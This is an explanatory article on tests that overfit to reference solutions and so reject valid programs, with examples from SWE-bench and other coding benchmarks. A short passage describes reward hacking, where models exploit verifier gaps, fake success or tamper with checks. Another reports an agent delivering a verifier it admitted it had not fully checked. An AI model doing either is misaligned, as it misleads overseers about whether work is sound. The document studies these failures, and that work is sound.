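# Tests that overfit to a reference solution, and how to detect verifiers that reject valid programs

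## Tests, reference solutions and valid alternatives

A test overfits to a reference solution when it requires a detail of that solution that the task doesn't specify. The term comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it fits the random quirks of its sample as well as the underlying pattern. Here the sample is a single program. The test's author saw what that program did and wrote some of it into the test as though the task required it. A programmer who reads only the task can then write a correct solution that fails because it handles that detail differently.

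Tests do almost all the grading of machine-written code, because a benchmark may hold hundreds of tasks and receive programs from dozens of AI models, far more than anyone will read. Each task has three parts. The specification is everything the solver learns about the task, which includes a written request and often a body of existing code. The reference solution is a known answer that ships with the task (papers also call it the gold patch or the oracle solution). The verifier, usually a set of tests that the solver cannot see, runs the submitted program and returns pass or fail. Nobody compares the submission with the reference solution line by line, and the solver is meant to be free to write something quite different.

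### A small example

Suppose the specification reads: "Write a function `dedupe` that removes duplicates from a list of integers. If the list contains a missing value, raise a clear error." The reference solution goes through the list from left to right and keeps each number the first time it appears:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    if None in items:
        raise ValueError("dedupe: missing values not allowed")
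    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

`None` is Python's marker for a missing value, and `ValueError` is one of its standard error types. The test author runs this function on two inputs and turns what comes out into two tests:

```python
def test_duplicates():
    assert dedupe([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]

def test_missing():
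    with pytest.raises(ValueError) as e:
        dedupe([1, None])
    assert str(e.value) == "dedupe: missing values not allowed"
```

Now a second programmer submits this:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    for i, x in enumerate(items):
        if x is None:
            raise ValueError(f"item {i} is missing")
    return sorted(set(items))
```

This program removes the duplicates, and its error message is arguably clearer than the reference's because it gives the position of the gap. It fails both tests because the first requires `[3, 1, 2]` but gets `[1, 2, 3]`, and the second requires one particular sentence. The program is a valid alternative, meaning that it meets the specification but differs from the reference solution. The output order and message wording are incidental choices, which are properties of the reference that the specification leaves open. A test that requires an incidental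 choice is overspecified.

A third programmer is careless and looks for a missing value only at the end of the list:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    if items[-1] is None:
        raise ValueError("dedupe: missing values not allowed")
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

The program passes both tests because its last line keeps first occurrences in order, as the reference does, and the only test with a missing value happens to put that value last. But the program also accepts `[None, 1]` without raising an error, and it crashes on an empty list.

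| Program | Meets the specification | Verdict | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | yes | pass | none |
| Sorts, and names the position of the gap | yes | fail | false rejection |
| Checks only the last item | no | pass | false acceptance |
| Returns the list unchanged | no | fail | none |

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) judges tests by whether they would pass every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write if they knew the codebase and had read the specification, but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. On the paper's scale, a standard exception type is something a careful reader would infer, so requiring a `ValueError` is probably fair. A test that requires an exact message or a fixed order accepts only one of several valid choices. This applies to the first test, although one could argue that any sensible programmer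 would keep the original order.

The objection still has some force. Aggarwal and Hu checked their method on tasks that human annotators had cleared and that nearly all the leading AI submissions solved. The method still flagged a few, including one whose tests required a de-duplicated list in a fixed order and another whose tests required an exact error message. The solvers had made the choices that the tests expected. So an overspecified test may do little visible harm while solvers share the habits of the person who wrote the reference, but it can reject valid programs from solvers who don't.

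### Two sets of programs

Let *C* be the set of programs that meet the specification and *A* the set of programs that the verifier accepts. For a perfect verifier, *A* = *C*. Programs in *C* but not in *A* are false rejections, and programs in *A* but not in *C* are false acceptances. A verifier can produce both, as the two `dedupe` tests do.

The two errors arise differently. A verifier normally demands that every test pass, so if test *i* accepts the set *A*ᵢ, then

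*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ.

To avoid false rejections, every test must accept all of *C*, so a single overspecified assertion can cause the suite to reject a correct program. To avoid false acceptances, the suite only needs at least one test that catches each wrong program. Because a program must pass every test, adding a test can never enlarge *A*. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 39 benchmarks and evaluation studies, and caution that whether the newly rejected programs are really faulty depends on what the new test assumes.

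The errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. One wrong program that passes shows that a test suite is too weak, but a failure proves nothing by itself, as Aggarwal and Hu note, because either the program or the test may be wrong. Someone has to check the program against the specification, and specifications are written in ordinary, imprecise prose, so the boundary of the set *C* is unclear in practice. Wu and colleagues cite a study whose reviewers inspected 77 machine-written patches that passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

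Papers in this field use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses, depending on whether the "positive" thing is a correct program or a discovered bug. In *CodeContests+* (2025), a collection of tests for competitive-programming problems, and *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a false positive is an incorrect solution that passes the tests. In *TOGLL* (2024), a system in which language models write assertions, a false positive is the reverse error, an assertion that fails on a correct program. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, run each test on a buggy and a fixed version of the same code. They call a test that fails on the fixed version a "false negative" if it passes on the buggy one and a "false positive" if it fails on both, so the same fault has two names. Wu and colleagues use the terms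 "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which avoid this confusion.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The best-known real case is SWE-bench, a benchmark built from the history of open-source software. Much of that software is hosted on GitHub, where an issue is a posted bug report or feature request and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests to twelve popular Python projects. It kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Further filtering left 2,294.

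A script cuts each of these pull requests in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the tests, and everything else becomes the reference solution. The text of the issue, together with the project's code as it stood before the change, becomes the specification. The benchmark's builders then run the tests twice, before and after applying the reference solution, and sort them by what happens:

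- Tests that go from failing to passing are the evaluation tests (`FAIL_TO_PASS` in the benchmark's files). They check that the fix works.
- Tests that pass both times are the regression tests (`PASS_TO_PASS`). They check that the fix has broken nothing else.

The median task has one evaluation test and 51 regression tests.

To grade a submission, the benchmark's software restores the project to its old state, installs it, adds the test files, applies the submitted patch (a file that lists which lines to change), runs the tests and reads the log. The task counts as solved only if every evaluation test and every regression test passes. There is no partial credit, so a submission that fails one unfair assertion fails the whole task. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch that still won't apply after an automatic attempt to fix it scores zero.

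By the time a task goes live, this procedure has tried only two programs: the unfixed code, which is outside *C* and must fail, and the reference solution, which is inside *C* and must pass. The `dedupe` tests would pass this check, because neither program shows how the tests treat a correct solution that differs from the reference.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They noted that models may produce solutions that differ from the original pull request, and they tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced in the reference solution, because a solver cannot guess an arbitrary name. Their filter looked for the errors that a missing name typically causes, but it missed some tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a pylint task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`,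 a name that does not appear in the issue. That task had also passed a later screening by professional developers.

A filter for names does not catch tests that require an exact message. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced that screened version, gives a real example of the same problem as the `dedupe` message, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` parameter and asks whether they are missing something. The test requires a warning that the parameter is deprecated, in one exact wording that mentions versions 0.22 and 0.24. The developers settled on that wording while discussing the pull request, which the solver cannot see. A solver who makes the parameter work fails, and so does one who adds a deprecation warning with different wording.

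False acceptances occur in the same benchmark. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examine an issue in the algebra library SymPy, where creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even though the coordinates were real. One AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The patch passed the tests, but the library now accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which the reference solution still rejects. Wang and colleagues also note that SWE-bench runs only the test files changed in the original pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks behaviour covered by the project's other tests.

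### When programs overfit to tests

Most writing about bad tests concerns false acceptance, and it predates AI coding agents. Much of the early work in automated program repair used software to search for patches that make a failing test suite pass. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that earlier evaluations had used the same tests to construct and judge patches, so they could not distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fit the tests. Researchers in the field now call a patch that passes its tests "plausible" and reserve "correct" for patches that meet a stronger standard.

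Reward hacking is the same failure in the training of AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well, so the model may learn to exploit gaps in the verifier. Some answers go further and fake the signs of success or tamper with the checking itself.

In all these cases the program is fitted to the tests, so some incorrect programs pass (those in *A* but outside *C*) and scores are too high. An overspecified test is instead fitted to the reference program, so it rejects some correct programs (those in *C* but outside *A*) and scores are too low. Fixing the first fault means adding requirements to the tests, while fixing the second means removing them.

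The older field's definitions are awkward for studying the second fault. *ComPass* (2026), a recent tool for judging patches, counts a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix, and as overfitting otherwise. Zhao and colleagues treat any implementation whose visible output differs from the fixed version as buggy. This convention is sensible for labelling thousands of tests consistently, but it makes the reference solution's incidental choices part of the definition of correctness. Under it, the sorting version of `dedupe` is wrong, and no test of the output's order can count as overspecified. Finding overspecified tests requires defining *C* by the specification and using the reference solution as evidence about it.

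### Who meets the problem

Benchmark builders are the first to encounter tests that reject valid programs, because they tend to inherit their tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of a successor benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, explains that developers write a pull request's tests to validate one specific change and never meant them as a neutral standard for every possible solution. Writing new verifiers does not by itself avoid the problem. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive abandoned software, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 denied credit to correct work and two admitted incorrect work. In all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model, which is an easy mistake because a false rejection looks the same from the outside as a model that cannot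 do the task.

When test results are used to train a model, a false rejection withholds the reward from a correct program or removes the program from the training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) therefore audits a set of training tasks for both false rejections and false acceptances. Language models from two families rate every assertion in the evaluation tests and look for wrong patches that pass. The cleaned release contains 1,087 tasks, including 184 with repaired task statements.

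The newest group is AI agents that write their own checks, either to test their work or to filter training data. They may have no reference solution, in which case the agent's own idea of a solution can take its place. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers, instructs its agents not to invent a reference answer and to check only what the task verifiably requires. In one of its comparisons, a verifier written by the coding agent Qwen Code rejected the only correct one of seven candidates.

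In *VerifierBench*, a benchmark for verifiers that agents write, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that writing a verifier is harder than it looks because it must accept every valid solution, while a solver needs to find only one. In one case, the task was to handle a bank customer's credit-card request. The agent's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query that only reads the customer's dispute history. All nine valid solutions in the hidden test set used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. The agent's own trial solution did not include the query, so testing it could not have exposed the omission. That trial also failed, because the agent had used up its budget for running code. The agent acknowledged that it had not finished checking whether a correct solution would pass, but delivered the verifier anyway.

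## How a reference solution's incidental choices enter the tests

Nobody sets out to write an overspecified test. Such tests are a by-product of the usual way of making tests from a known solution, which has five steps:

1. Choose some inputs.
2. Run the reference solution on them.
3. Store what it returns as the expected values.
4. Write assertions that compare a submission's results with those values, and perhaps check other effects such as errors or new files.
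5. Keep the tests that pass on the reference solution and fail on the unfixed code.

A developer who writes tests for a pull request may do the first four steps by hand, and may type an expected value instead of copying it. The effect is much the same, because the developer adjusts the test until the new code passes.

In *SCICODEPILE*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure for 200 scientific programming tasks. They gave each function's description and reference implementation to GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, which wrote an average of 7.3 assertions per task. Solvers write these functions from scratch, so the researchers had no unfixed code on which to check that the tests failed. They kept a task if its reference ran through the tests without error. Two reviewers then checked 40 tasks by hand to see whether the tests covered the described requirements, the reference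 passed, and everything ran in the sandbox. They found no problems in 34 tasks and minor faults in six, such as missing edge cases or overly permissive assertions, which the researchers proposed to fix by adding or tightening assertions. None of these checks would reveal an assertion that was too strict. The best model solved 12.3% of the tasks on its first attempt, but without other correct solutions to run, it is unclear how many of the failed assertions were due to errors in the model's code.

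The third step causes the problem. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of results that the specification permits for an input *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be what the reference returns. If the reference is correct, *r*(*x*) belongs to *S*(*x*). A test that accepts only *r*(*x*) is harmless when *S*(*x*) has one member, but it can reject valid programs when there are more. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, the `dedupe` specification permits six results, one for each ordering of 1, 2 and 3, and the test accepts only one of them. With `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, the reference and the sorting version both return `[1, 2, 3]`, so the same kind of assertion would have passed both. A test author who picks awkward inputs to catch more bugs will therefore also tend to expose more incidental choices.

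Incidental choices compound because a submission must pass every test. Suppose a task leaves *k* details open, the tests fix all of them, and a careful solver matches the reference on each with probability *q*. If the matches are independent, the solver passes with probability *q*ᵏ. For ten details at 90% each, that is about 35%. This figure is only an illustration, since real solvers share habits and their matches are not independent.

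Stored outputs can also be the right test. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of 244 tasks from six scientific software projects, includes a task in which a model had to compute the geometry of a wormhole. The reference solution sums a series by pairing the terms for *n* and −*n*, while the model's program summed the terms in order from −*N* to *N*. The model also made two mathematical errors, and its program gave 2.26 where the stored value was 80.18. After the researchers corrected two lines, the program matched the stored results, although it still summed the series in its own way. The problem has only one correct answer, apart from rounding, so checking the answer did not require programs to use the reference's method.

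### Why the filter cannot remove the fault

The fifth step looks like quality control, but, as in SWE-bench, it tries only the reference and the unfixed code.

A verifier that rejects any submission whose source code differs from the reference by even one character would pass the filter, because it accepts the reference and rejects the unfixed code. But it would also reject every other valid solution. A verifier that accepts everything except the unfixed code would pass the filter too. The filter can't distinguish either one from a perfect verifier because it only checks the verdicts on the reference and the unfixed code.

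Running the reference solution more times does little to keep its incidental choices out of the tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026), a benchmark in which AI models rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they cannot read, runs each test on the original program several times and discards any test that does not pass consistently. This removes tests that depend on choices that vary between runs, such as a random order, but not tests that depend on choices the program makes the same way every time.

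The filter can also delete correct tests. If the reference has a bug and someone writes a correct test from the specification that exposes it, the reference fails that test, and the fifth step deletes the test and keeps the bug. Requiring tests to fail on the unfixed code doesn't keep out incidental choices that came with the fix. A test for any new behaviour in the pull request will fail before the change and pass after it, whether or not the task asked for that behaviour.

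Other checks on test quality can add to the pressure. Yang and colleagues use a linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, to flag weak assertions. It flags any assertion of the form "A or B", on the grounds that a test should check for one exact outcome, and any search for text shorter than 15 characters. One flagged test accepted output that began with either `gcc -c` or `clang -c`, the commands of two different compilers. Together with trial runs on the original and on a dummy program, such rules cut the share of tests that a trivially wrong program passes from 18.5% to 3.7%. They suit ProgramBench, where the solver can find out which command the original prints. Where a specification leaves the choice open, "A or B" may be the correct assertion, and following the rule would mean rewriting it to accept only the reference's answer.

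Hiding the reference solution from the test author does not easily solve the problem either. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifiers written by *Veritas* and by every plain coding agent in its comparison rejected more than half of the reference solutions.

### The origin in regression testing

Recording a program's output makes sense in regression testing, where programmers re-run old tests after a change to see whether it broke anything. In snapshot testing, a tool runs the program once, saves the output in a file (a "snapshot" or "golden file") and reports any later difference. This is useful for old code that nobody fully understands. Programmers may not know what the right output is, but they don't want to change the current output by accident, so they deliberately record it, quirks included.

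Snapshot testing is safe because the tool compares a program with its own earlier version, so most incidental choices carry over unchanged, and because a developer reviews each difference. If the new output is intended or harmless, the developer accepts it and the tool overwrites the snapshot.

A benchmark removes both conditions. The solver has never seen the reference, and nobody reviews a mismatch before it counts as a failure. Mismatches used to show that something had changed, but the benchmark treats them as errors in the program.

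The reference solution's incidental choices affect evaluation tests more than regression tests. A regression test records behaviour the project already had, which the solver can learn by reading and running the existing code. An evaluation test may record a choice the developers made while writing the fix, which appears nowhere in what the solver receives.

### What the tests pick up

The table below groups the incidental choices by what the test holds fixed. The cases come from benchmarks used to compare AI models, or from audits of those benchmarks.

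| What the test fixes | Real case | Valid work that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A name or module path | A pylint test imports `get_annotation` | The same logic under another name |
| An exact message | A scikit-learn test requires one deprecation warning | The same warning in other words |
| An order | A test requires a de-duplicated list in one order | The same items in another order |
| A sentinel value | django-16667 requires the string "0-0-0" | Returning the values that the user submitted |
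| Internal state | django-11790 requires the stored integer 255 | Storing the text "255" |
| The place of the fix | django-13794 requires that lazy integers can be added | A repair inside the template filter |
| A numerical tolerance | Four limits in the software-revival study | Following the prescribed method |
| An iteration cap | A PySCF test allows nine cycles | Reaching the same answer in about 16 |
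| Other parts of the pull request | sympy-18199 tests three fixes | Making the one fix that the task describes |

A missing name can fail every test in a file, including tests that never use it. The error log that OpenAI published for the pylint task shows that the test file imports `get_annotation` at the top. If a submission has no function with that name, Python raises an import error before it runs any of the tests in that file. *AInsteinBench* addresses this problem by extracting every function and class that the reference introduced, keeping the ones that the tests use, and adding their names, parameters and types to the task description, so that the required names are part of the specification.

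Tests that check a program's internals are harder to excuse, since users never see those internals. Aggarwal and Hu describe django-11790, where the task is to restore the HTML attribute `maxlength` to the username box on Django's login form. The test requires the attribute's value in the form's internal data to be the integer 255. A patch that stores the text "255", as one of Django's own field classes does, produces the same web page but fails the test.

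Calls to private helpers, which are functions meant only for use inside a module, belong to the same group. In an invented example from Aggarwal and Hu, someone reports that saving a user whose name contains an emoji causes a crash. Instead of saving a user, the test calls a helper named `_normalize_name()` and passes only if the helper replaces the emoji with a question mark. A fix that saved the name intact would resolve the reported bug but fail the test.

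Sometimes the test contradicts the specification. In pylint-4661, another of Aggarwal and Hu's cases, the issue asks for pylint to stop keeping its data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a common standard, which puts data in `~/.local/share/`. The test requires the cache directory instead, because the reference uses it. A solver who follows the issue fails, and none of the 30 highest-ranked public submissions solves the task. In such a case, the reference itself may not meet the specification.

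A pull request may also include tests for changes the task doesn't describe, even if each test is good on its own. OpenAI's February 2026 audit describes sympy-18199, which comes from a pull request that fixed three separate problems in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The benchmark's filter could not have caught this, because applying the whole pull request makes all three groups of tests go from failing to passing.

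### Two Django tasks in detail

Aggarwal and Hu's automated judges flag 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified as overspecified. Two tasks in the benchmark show that an overspecified test can look reasonable.

The first, django-16667, concerns a form element that lets a user pick a year, a month and a day. If someone sends the form with an enormous number in one of these fields, Python cannot build the date and the page crashes with an `OverflowError`. The issue asks that it should not crash. In simplified form, the repaired code looks like this:

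```python
try:
    date = datetime.date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
except ValueError:       # existing code: no such date
    return f"{y}-{m}-{d}"
except OverflowError:    # the reference's addition
    return "0-0-0"
```

The string "0-0-0" is a sentinel, a stand-in value that signals a special condition. The test submits a huge number and requires exactly that string in return. The test crashes on the unfixed code and passes on the reference, so it enters the benchmark.

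The issue never says what the code should return. A solver who looks for guidance in the surrounding code will find some, and it points the other way. For other impossible dates, such as 31 February, the element already hands back the values that the user submitted. The obvious repair is to treat the overflow in the same way, which takes one changed line:

```python
except (ValueError, OverflowError):
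    return f"{y}-{m}-{d}"
```

This stops the crash and follows the project's own convention, but it fails the test. Neither string is a real date, so there seems to be little reason for the test to require a particular one.

The test for django-13794 requires the repair to be in a particular place. Django's page templates have a filter called `add`, which adds two numbers or joins two pieces of text. Django also has lazy strings, objects that stand in for text and compute it only when needed, which is useful for translations. In the reported issue, joining an ordinary string to a lazy one with `add` gives an empty result.

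One solution is to make Django's lazy objects support the `+` operator, which also makes the filter work. Another is to repair the filter itself, for instance by converting lazy strings to ordinary ones before joining them. Aggarwal and Hu note that a fix inside the filter passes the filter's tests. It fails another test, which adds two lazy integers with `+` and doesn't involve the filter, although the issue mentions neither integers nor the operator.

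A maintainer might well prefer the more general repair in review, since it removes the cause rather than a symptom. But if the grade depends on that preference, it should be in the specification, where solvers can read it.

### Caps and tolerances in scientific code

*AInsteinBench* uses the term "over-coverage" for numerical software tests that encode one implementation strategy and so reject other scientifically valid fixes. It uses "under-coverage" for tests weak enough to accept spurious fixes. Experts in each field reviewed the tests for both problems. When tests were too weak, they added cases. When tests prescribed irrelevant details, they removed those assertions and checked scientific properties within a suitable tolerance.

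The benchmark's main example of over-coverage comes from PySCF, a quantum chemistry package. To find the energy of an atom, PySCF starts from a guess about the electrons, computes the field they would produce, uses the field to improve the guess, and repeats until the result stops changing, or converges. A technique called DIIS speeds this up by combining the results of earlier rounds. One oxygen calculation converged without DIIS but failed to converge with it. The maintainers fixed this by changing how DIIS handles the atom's symmetry. Their test requires the calculation to converge within nine rounds to an energy of about −74.79 in atomic units.

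A model found another fix that applied the mixing separately to electrons of each spin, then combined the two groups. With this fix, the calculation from the bug report settled reliably and matched the reference energy to at least nine decimal places. But it typically needed around 16 rounds, so it failed the test, even though the bug report contained nothing about speed.

A cap on rounds is reasonable to test. Without one, a calculation that never settles might run forever, and a method that needed thousands of rounds would be of little use. But the maintainers chose a number that suits their own fix, when a cap of 100 would still have caught a calculation that never settles.

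Tolerances, the largest errors that a test will accept, can go wrong in a similar way. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, the September 2026 study of software revival, also had AI agents build engineering programs from written specifications, including a circuit simulator and an accounting system. Its researchers first calibrated the verifiers by running their reference implementations through them. Later they added an "achievability probe", in which they solved every case by the method the specification prescribes and recorded the resulting error. When they first used the probe, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet, so a solver who followed the instructions exactly would have failed. They dropped one case because they could not show that its threshold was achievable.

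### When the reference marks its own work

Calibration had missed those tolerances because, when the expected values come from the reference, running the reference through the verifier compares *r*(*x*) with *r*(*x*). The two match exactly, whatever the reference does. The comparison is informative only when the expected values come from an independent source, such as the statistical results certified by the US standards institute NIST, which the study used for one of its tasks.

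One error of this kind was in a program that imitates an industrial controller. Such controllers work in repeated scans, in which they read their inputs, run their program and set their outputs. The study's reference produced its results one scan later than in the specification's worked example. Calibration could not have exposed this error, and the researchers found it only when three models independently produced identical logs that were one scan earlier than the reference's. In another task, the reference scaled foreign-currency amounts by a factor that the specification never defined. The researchers now recommend storing a small set of hand-calculated expected results with each task because, they write, expectations copied from the implementation "test nothing".

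Only two of the study's 28 verifier defects were false acceptances. One verifier set its pass mark at 90% of the cases and so accepted a circuit with a proven error. The other, for a fluid-dynamics task, relied on a figure reported by the submission itself and gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing.

The ratio of 24 false rejections to two false acceptances is weak evidence about verifiers in general. The researchers say that the counts describe the history of their audit and cannot be compared with the models' failure rates. The way they found the defects may also have skewed the ratio. People tend to investigate when a strong model fails a task it should manage, but rarely when it passes, so false acceptances were less likely to be found.

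### When the reference's behaviour is the requirement

Some tasks require the solver to copy the reference's behavior. In ProgramBench, the solver receives a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and must write a new program that behaves identically. The solver may run the original any number of times but cannot read or decompile the file. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An AI agent wrote most of the tests by running the original on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. In the notation used above, *S*(*x*) contains only *r*(*x*) for every input, so recording the reference's output amounts to writing down the specification.

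Yang and colleagues therefore call a test overspecified only if it checks a detail that the instructions do not state and the solver cannot discover. They count all consistent, observable behaviour, mainly because a solver can learn any expected result by running the same command, and because they concluded after several rounds of annotation that people cannot reliably separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation. For example, whether the eighth decimal place matters depends on whether the program plots a chart or steers a satellite.

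The tests do leave the implementation open. Models chose the original's programming language in exactly half of 1,800 runs. Solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The researchers also looked for tests that might depend on rounding or similar accidents. They identified five tasks where this was plausible, including a molecular simulator and two mapping tools, but found no such assertions in any of them.

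The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, and solvers cannot, so a test may check a corner case that no solver would think to try. Yang and colleagues reply that this makes a task hard but not impossible, and that a review of all 200 programs found no supported feature that was entirely missing from what the solver receives. That answers the charge that the tasks are unfair in principle, but it's a less convincing defence of the headline score, because a task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the median task has 770 tests. MirrorCode, a similar project, was more selective, using four hand-vetted programs whose documentation came closer to a full specification.

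A benchmark that includes the original program still needs a rule for whether the program or the specification has authority. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which measures how well coding agents write tests from a specification, also has a reference program to run. However, under its diagnostic rules, a test is at fault if it asserts behaviour that the specification does not entail, or "exact incidental values".

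The same assertion can therefore be fair in one benchmark and unfair in another. If django-16667 were a ProgramBench task, a solver could enter an enormous year, see that the output is "0-0-0", and copy it. In SWE-bench, the solver has only the issue, which doesn't contain that string, and the unfixed code, which crashes on that input.

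## Writing tests with and without sight of the reference solution

Hiding the reference solution from the test author may prevent tests that require its incidental choices, since someone who has never seen the string "0-0-0" is unlikely to require it. But the reference also helps the author write tests, so it is hard to decide whether to hide it, and anyone who builds a verifier has to make this decision early.

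A test needs an input and some description of the expected result. An author who can run a correct reference can use *r*(*x*), which is always a permitted result, but doesn't learn whether the specification permits others. An author who has only the specification must work out the result unaided and will sometimes get it wrong. A wrong expected value lies outside *S*(*x*), so the test rejects every correct program, including the reference. Hiding the reference keeps its incidental choices out of the tests, but the author must guess wherever the specification is silent and may introduce other incidental choices. For example, someone who writes tests for `dedupe` from the request alone might assume that the output should be sorted, and those tests would fail the reference and pass the sorting version.

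### Copying from a correct reference

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coding agents follow a reference implementation when writing tests, even when told to treat the requirement as the standard. The researchers split the descriptions of 30 features from 13 Python projects into 291 single requirements. Agents received one requirement at a time, along with the project's code and a reference implementation, and wrote a set of checks for it. The researchers ran these checks on the correct implementation, on a program that breaks the requirement, and on at least one "valid alternative".

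The alternatives are programs that meet the requirement under test but break a neighbouring one. They are valid only with respect to the requirement under test, so a check that rejects one of them is testing more than that requirement.

The four agents' checks caught the broken program on 65% to 82% of the tasks, and rejected the correct implementation or a valid alternative on 15% to 27%. No agent got every verdict right on more than 63% of the tasks.

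The researchers repeated 100 of the tasks with the broken program as the reference to see how much the checks depended on the code the agents could see. The agents did not know in either condition whether the reference was correct. Each cell in the table gives two shares of tasks, the first with the correct reference and the second with the broken one.

| Model behind the agent | Every verdict right | Broken program caught | Correct program rejected |
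|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |

When their checks failed the broken program, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always attributed the failure to a fault in the checks, and their final checks often accepted the broken program. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly attributed the failure to the program, but their checks also contained conditions that the requirement doesn't impose, so those checks failed the correct program more often than before.

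On these 100 tasks, the agents raised false alarms on 12% to 23% but rejected the correct reference on only 0% to 15%. For GLM-5.3, every false alarm came from checks that passed the reference and failed an alternative. The usual filter, which runs new tests on the reference, would have approved all of those checks.

Zhong and colleagues always showed the agents some implementation, so their experiment cannot tell whether hiding it would have helped.

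### Copying from faulty code

Most research on whether tests copy the behavior of the code their writer has seen uses faulty code. A coding agent that writes tests for its own buggy program also works from faulty code, as does a benchmark author whose reference solution has a bug.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for each change from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse. Tests that passed only on the faulty code will reject the repair, and 83% to 91% of them would still have done so after several later changes to the project.

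Part of the imbalance arises because the procedure, like most test generators, has the model revise each test until it passes on the code the model is shown.

Models show the same tendency when they write or judge single assertions. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) paired correct and faulty versions of code from 24 Java projects with right and wrong assertions. Four models, all now old, mostly followed what the code did, even when it differed from what the developers intended. They did better when the tests used the developers' own naming, probably because good names convey some of that intention.

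*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the tests that 11 models wrote when given a task description and either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the correct solution passed 80.4% of the tests written with correct code in view, but only 57.1% of those written with incorrect code in view. So incorrect code misled the models even though they also had the task description.

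Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written before any code existed caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

A test can trigger a fault, by running an input on which the program misbehaves, but fail to detect it because the test's expected value is wrong. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), tests written to reach every part of the code detected 18.2% of HumanEval faults, although they triggered roughly three times as many. Tests written to cover every part of the task description detected 48.9%. A fault counted as detected only if the tests also passed on correct solutions. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also finds that model-written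 tests trigger faults fairly well but detect very few, mainly because their expected values are wrong.

This is a good reason to hide an agent's own code from it while it writes tests. It is a weaker reason to hide reference solutions, which are usually correct. A test author who copies expected values from a correct solution at least gets ones that the specification permits.

### One attempt from the description alone

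*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks on the same 2,464 solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with much more thorough tests. By those tests, 1,560 solutions were correct and 904 were wrong. In the judging task, a model saw a problem's description and one solution, and answered whether the solution was correct. In the authoring task, the same model wrote a test suite from the description alone, and the researchers ran the solutions through it.

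The Qwen2.5 models, in four sizes, judged programs well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.90 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the judge accepts every correct program and no wrong one. But their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. The suites rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong solutions, which is less impressive than it sounds, because a suite that fails nearly every program will also fail nearly every wrong one.

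In a closer look at one of the models, using a stricter prompt, 115 of its 164 suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an assertion failed, while only 15 crashed. In most cases the model had picked a sensible input but computed the wrong output for it. When the researchers replaced the wrong values with what the reference returned, the suites still rejected about 95% of the wrong solutions, so the model had chosen its inputs well.

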